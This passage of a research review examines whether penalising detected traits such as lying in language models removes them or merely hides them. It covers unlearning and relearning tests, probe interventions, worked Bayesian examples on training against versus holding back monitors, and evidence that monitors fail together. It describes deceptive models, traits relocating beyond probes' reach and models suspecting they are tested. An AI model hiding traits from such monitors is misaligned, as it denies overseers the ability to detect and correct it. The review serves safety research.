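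A failed intervention is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the direction that best detects a property may not be the one the model uses. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read the digits carried in an addition, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. In one test, Jayabahu used a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals. One direction recovered the secret bit perfectly, but adding that direction to the model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

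Fel and colleagues found a similar gap between two directions they penalised in the bird classifier. Using the difference between the average activations for water and land backgrounds as the direction gave about 90% accuracy on the worst combination, compared with about 80% for a logistic probe's direction. Testers should therefore try several ways of finding a direction before concluding that a representation has no effect. The backup components described earlier can also compensate for an intervention and make a representation look unused.

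A model can also keep a trait just below the point where it affects the output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied small networks in which a suppressed feature stayed below a neuron's activation threshold, and restoring a single constant from an earlier version of the network partly exposed it. Restoring the constant did not work when the internal representation had been free to adapt. The paper recommends testing inputs where the feature is absent. It also recommends checking separately whether an output is weak and whether it still distinguishes the cases, since an output that has shrunk a hundredfold may still rank every case correctly.

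### Speed of relearning

If further training quickly restores a trait, the network may have kept most of what the trait requires. But it is hard to tell what counts as quick. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps a model takes to recover a fact is not enough on its own to tell whether the fact was hidden or the model learned it again.

Their solution is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test on others. They chose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 different ones. Since the retraining could not teach the test answers, any recovery had to come from information still in the weights. They measured

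recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Three unlearning methods mostly hid facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training. The recovery rate for these facts was at least 88%.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after retraining, so these methods may have removed nearly everything. An installed trait may therefore be easier to remove than a natural one, which limits what any experiment with installed traits can show about real models. Clymer suggests checking whether traits that took more steps to install also take more steps to remove. If they do, lightly trained test models are a poor guide to real models.

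Deeb and Roger also tested their method on birthdays that they knew were hidden. They trained the first half of a model's layers on these birthdays, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. But the method could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, because restoring some facts would not restore the rest.

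Traits are harder than facts to split into one set for retraining and another for testing. Suppose a model used to lie about 100 subjects, and testers retrain it to lie about 50 of them. If it then lies about the other 50, the trait may have survived, or the model may have learned to lie in general from the retraining. If Clymer is right that a few examples can change a propensity, even a model that never lied might do this. The test therefore needs a second model that was never taught to lie and receives the same retraining. Only the difference between how the two models behave on the other 50 subjects counts as evidence that the trait survived.

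Kaleem made such a comparison for facts, measuring how much Qwen models gained from retraining. On a scale from the never-taught model's gain (0%) to the fully taught model's gain (100%), models unlearned with negative preference optimisation fell between 70% and 84%. Kaleem used only one never-taught model, so it is unclear how much of the difference could be chance.

Retraining every model takes a lot of compute. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes a score that might reduce how much retraining is needed. It measures how accessible forgotten knowledge still is inside a model before any relearning. Among models unlearned by the same method, one version of the score correlated with later recovery at 0.71. The score could help testers choose which models to retrain, but it could not replace retraining because it could not predict which facts would return.

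### Reading the results together

The table compares the penalised model with a model that never had the trait. "Level" means that any difference between the two is within the variation between random seeds.

| Trait's behaviour in new situations | Fresh probes | Changing what they find | Relearning | Outcome supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Level | No effect | Level | Removal |
| Level | Above | No effect | Level | Removal, with unused information left behind |
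| Level | Level or above | No effect | Faster | Suppression, and the trait may return |
| Above | Above | Changes behaviour | Faster | Relocation to a new encoding or place |
| Above | Level | No effect | Faster | Relocation to a form the probes miss |

Comparison with the other arms shows whether the penalty caused the result. If the original probe fails equally in the arm without a penalty, drift explains its failure. If the trait also disappears in the arm with an irrelevant penalty, the detector's signal was not needed to remove it.

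Here is an invented example. A model lies to users whose ID numbers satisfy an arbitrary rule. Developers penalise it on questions about money, where honest answers earn as much reward as lies, and then test it on other subjects. The intervention replaces the representation of a targeted ID with that of an ordinary one. The last column applies the scale that Kaleem used, on which 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is here the arm without a penalty:

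position = (result − never taught) / (no penalty − never taught)

| Measure (invented numbers) | Never taught | No penalty | Irrelevant penalty | Trait penalty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to targeted users about money | 1% | 96% | 94% | 2% | 0.01 |
| Lies to targeted users on new subjects | 1% | 88% | 86% | 35% | 0.39 |
| AUROC of the original probe | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
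| AUROC of the best fresh probe | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Fall in lying on new subjects after the intervention, in points | 0 | 80 | 79 | 31 | 0.39 |
| Lies on untrained subjects after relearning | 12% | 97% | 96% | 85% | 0.86 |

The trait appears to be gone when tested with the original probe and the money questions, but 39% of its effect remains on new subjects. Intervening on what the fresh probe found eliminates 31 of the 35 percentage points of lying on those subjects, so the model still uses it. This matches relocation, the fourth row of the table of outcomes, although the penalty also removed more than half of the trait's effect on new subjects. Drift can't explain the original probe's failure, because the probe still scored 0.90 without a penalty. If the intervention had changed nothing, the evidence for relocation would have been the lies themselves, and the testers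 would still have had to find the computation behind them.

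## Training on a detector or keeping it for checking

Developers can train a model against a detector, or keep the detector out of training and use it to check the finished model. If training can hide a trait as well as remove it, training against the detector makes a good score weaker evidence that the trait is absent. But a detector used only for checking does not improve the model, and if it flags the trait, developers still have to decide what to do.

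### Choosing a model and training one

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that the same test can be useful for choosing between models and nearly useless for training them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his example, in which developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model (one that does what they intend), but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

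Suppose they try 1,000 ideas and keep the test out of training.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 100 | 900 |
| Pass the test | 90 | 90 |
| Fail the test | 10 | 810 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned. The developers can train one model at a time, discard each one that fails and stop at the first that passes, which has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, this takes between five and six training runs on average.

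Now suppose they add a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a neighbour with almost the same weights that is just as misaligned but passes. If the penalty only moves each failing model to its passing neighbour, all 1,000 models pass and 100 are aligned. A model that passes then has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test.

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you first put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the winner may just have looked up the translation.

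The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about what gradient descent would do, as MacDermott acknowledges. The penalty might make some of the failing models aligned. If it did so for 400 of the 810 misaligned ones and hid the fault in the rest, half of all the models would be aligned. Training against the test would then produce the same share of aligned models as selecting with it, without discarding any runs. So the argument against training on the test depends on how often a penalty removes a trait rather than hiding it.

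### When selection achieves little

Selection helps much less if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. In MacDermott's second case, 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Passing the test then raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

Several weak tests could add up to a strong one. Seven tests of this quality with independent errors would raise the odds to 128:99, a chance of about 56%. Even if aligned models always passed, the developers would have to train about 56 models for each one that passed all seven. But if the tests all made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 2% however many the developers used.

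The training ideas have to be independent too. One commenter objected that they may not be, because many ideas will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. In an extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a failure suggests that the ideas don't work, so a model that passes on the second attempt has only a 10% chance, and one that passes on the third has about 1%. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will always get one eventually, and its overall chance of being aligned is 10%.

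Real developers also use the results of failed tests to choose what to try next, which makes selection a slow form of training. MacDermott agrees, but points out that machine-learning developers already choose between models by their scores on validation data, which they keep out of training. They can overfit to this data, but in practice this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data.

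### Training already contains partial tests

A reply to MacDermott disputes that measures divide cleanly into those for training and those for checking. Ordinary training already includes many partial measures of alignment, for instance when raters reward answers that look honest, and almost everything in a training objective is at least slightly correlated with alignment. Developers can therefore choose which measures to hold back, but they can't keep all of them out of training.

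The reply applies Bayes' rule separately to each way of training:

odds after a pass = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) × odds before the test

Training on a test usually lowers the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate, but it may raise the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested. In MacDermott's example, the ratio is 9 and the odds are 1:9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose that training on the test reduced the ratio to 1 but made 60% of models aligned. The test would then be worthless as a check, but developers would be more likely to get an aligned model than if they had used the test only for selection. If training made only 30% of models aligned, selection would give the better model, but only to developers who could afford five or six runs. Developers who could afford only one run would still do better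 to train on the test, because without that training their model would have a 10% chance of being aligned and would probably fail the test.

The stage at which developers train on a measure may also matter. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake a measure that it could easily fake later. If values learned early tend to last, developers could use the measure early to steer the model and accept that it will be uninformative at the end. The reply offers no experiment showing that early values last. It also gives a case where training on a measure does harm. Rewarding models for confessing few mistakes may favour a misaligned model that hides its mistakes over a mostly aligned one that reports them.

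The preferred use of a good test in the reply is on training runs that the developers plan to throw away. The developers would learn which training methods tend to produce aligned models, and could then use the best one for the run they plan to keep.

### Which detectors to hold back

Zvi would keep all of a model's internals and reasoning out of training. He argues that developers who train on these lose the ability to see what the model is doing when they need it most. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, extends the argument to outputs. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he thinks training on outputs fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems are harder to find.

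In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda objects that all alignment training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Bronson Schoen replies in a comment that there is such a reason, because a model's internal computation produces its reasoning, which in turn produces its behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning and the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour stops, they have no earlier stage left to check.

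Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes might still work. If all probes fail, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. Schoen also worried about the burden of proof, because he expects companies to use any method that helps them unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda thinks outsiders could easily test for this but would also have to show that the damaged tool was worth protecting.

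Daniel Kokotajlo would instead let developers train on some measures as long as they keep others for checking and never train on those or on anything remotely similar. A July 2026 post that builds on this rule would not exclude outputs, reasoning or internals in advance, but it argues that developers should prefer training against probes to training against monitors of written reasoning. They can fit new probes to other data and other layers, whereas if a computation moves from the text into the activations, no text monitor will find it. People can also read the reasoning directly, which they can't do with activations. The post concedes that a probe penalty changes what the model writes too.

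Goodfire proposes a similar split among interpretability tools, based on how much computation they need. Tools used in training must use little of it because they run constantly, while a check before deployment happens once and can be slow and thorough. Goodfire suggests training with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, and keeping activation oracles and automated research agents for testing. It admits that the split has a limit, because its most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, and all of them could miss a representation that violates it. Goodfire calls the proposal hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it to train a frontier model.

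*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favourable to using many detectors in training. It argues that if they differ enough, behaving well may be the easiest way to satisfy them all, though it may still be very important to hold some back. The post also suggests that developers do more than penalise what a detector finds. They could have a language model describe the misbehaviour, draw a general principle from the description, and train the model to reason with that principle. This might teach good behaviour more broadly, but the post reports no test of whether it causes less hiding than a penalty.

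*Don't you mean "the most conditionally forbidden technique?"* proposes another compromise, which is to apply interpretability-based training last, with no capability training afterwards, and run the safety evaluations on the model from before that step. This earlier version acts as the held-out check, since no penalty has taught it to hide anything. But the plan works only if the company shuts down both versions when the earlier one misbehaves, and the author doubts that a company would. The later version would look better, and nobody could easily tell how much of the improvement was real.

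If developers keep adjusting the training until any held-out detector stops firing, they have begun to optimise against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours trying to train out careless work and reward hacking, but says that a model caught scheming should probably not be deployed at all.

Nanda wants research before rules, partly because it isn't settled that interpretability is useful even for checking. "We don’t have lie detectors that I trust," he wrote in February 2026, and he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. If the tools can't yet detect a dangerous model, little is lost if training makes them unreliable. The case for protecting them is stronger now, because they have since revealed Mythos Preview's unstated suspicions that it was being tested. But they might still miss a trait in a model trained to hide it.

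Nanda also expects the harm to depend on what developers use the tools for. He thinks training a model to write tidier code, or to adapt to a user's culture, would damage lie detection less than training it to seem honest. He sees little immediate danger in the research because using a model's internals would be very awkward in the complex systems that train frontier models. A commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe's score to the reward would take at most a few days' work.

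### How often detectors fail together

Most of these positions depend on how often a held-out detector also misses what the training detector misses. An extension of MacDermott's example shows how much this rate matters. Suppose training against the first test has made every model pass it without making any more of them aligned, so the share of aligned models is still 10%. The developers then apply a second test, which 90% of aligned models pass.

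| Misaligned models that the second test misses | Chance of alignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the top row, the second test works as well as the first one did before training. In the bottom row, it passes aligned and misaligned models equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a model is aligned.

Two detectors can fail together either because they share blind spots from the start or because training against one weakens the other on cases it used to catch. Comparing their errors before training reveals only the shared blind spots.

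Shared blind spots seem to be common. Every probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed to distinguish truth from some other property, and some probes probably failed on the same property. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that when several monitors wrongly approved a payment, they had all read the same source of evidence. Giving each monitor different evidence may therefore help more than using models from different companies.

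Wong and colleagues give the clearest figures on detectors that weaken together. Their held-out judges, which never affected the reward, lost 70% to 79% as much accuracy as the judge used in training. All the judges read the same answers, so this is close to a worst case. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, so developers may do better to hold back a judge stronger than the one used in training, rather than one of the same strength. Letting a judge reason before giving its verdict did not reliably help, since it raised one judge's accuracy at the end of training and lowered another's.

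Probes have been more reliable in the gradient experiments. Fresh probes could still tell harmful text from harmless after the harmfulness training, and Wehner and Fritz's held-out toxicity probes worked almost as well with a penalty as without one. But the harmfulness probes scored text that the model had not written, and the toxicity penalty barely changed the model's behaviour. Neither result shows whether a fresh probe would find a trait that training strongly rewarded and that the model had learned to hide.

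Training against one detector can also weaken another that reads something different. Schoen's argument relies on the model's reasoning staying informative when developers train only on behaviour. The island puzzle showed that this can fail, because penalising the model's explanations also made its reasoning less open. The effect may be stronger in one direction than the other. Training against a probe might leave a text monitor mostly intact, while training against the text monitor might make every other monitor that reads the same text useless. Researchers would therefore have to train against each detector in turn and measure the effect on all the others, as the experiment proposed earlier would do for auditing methods.
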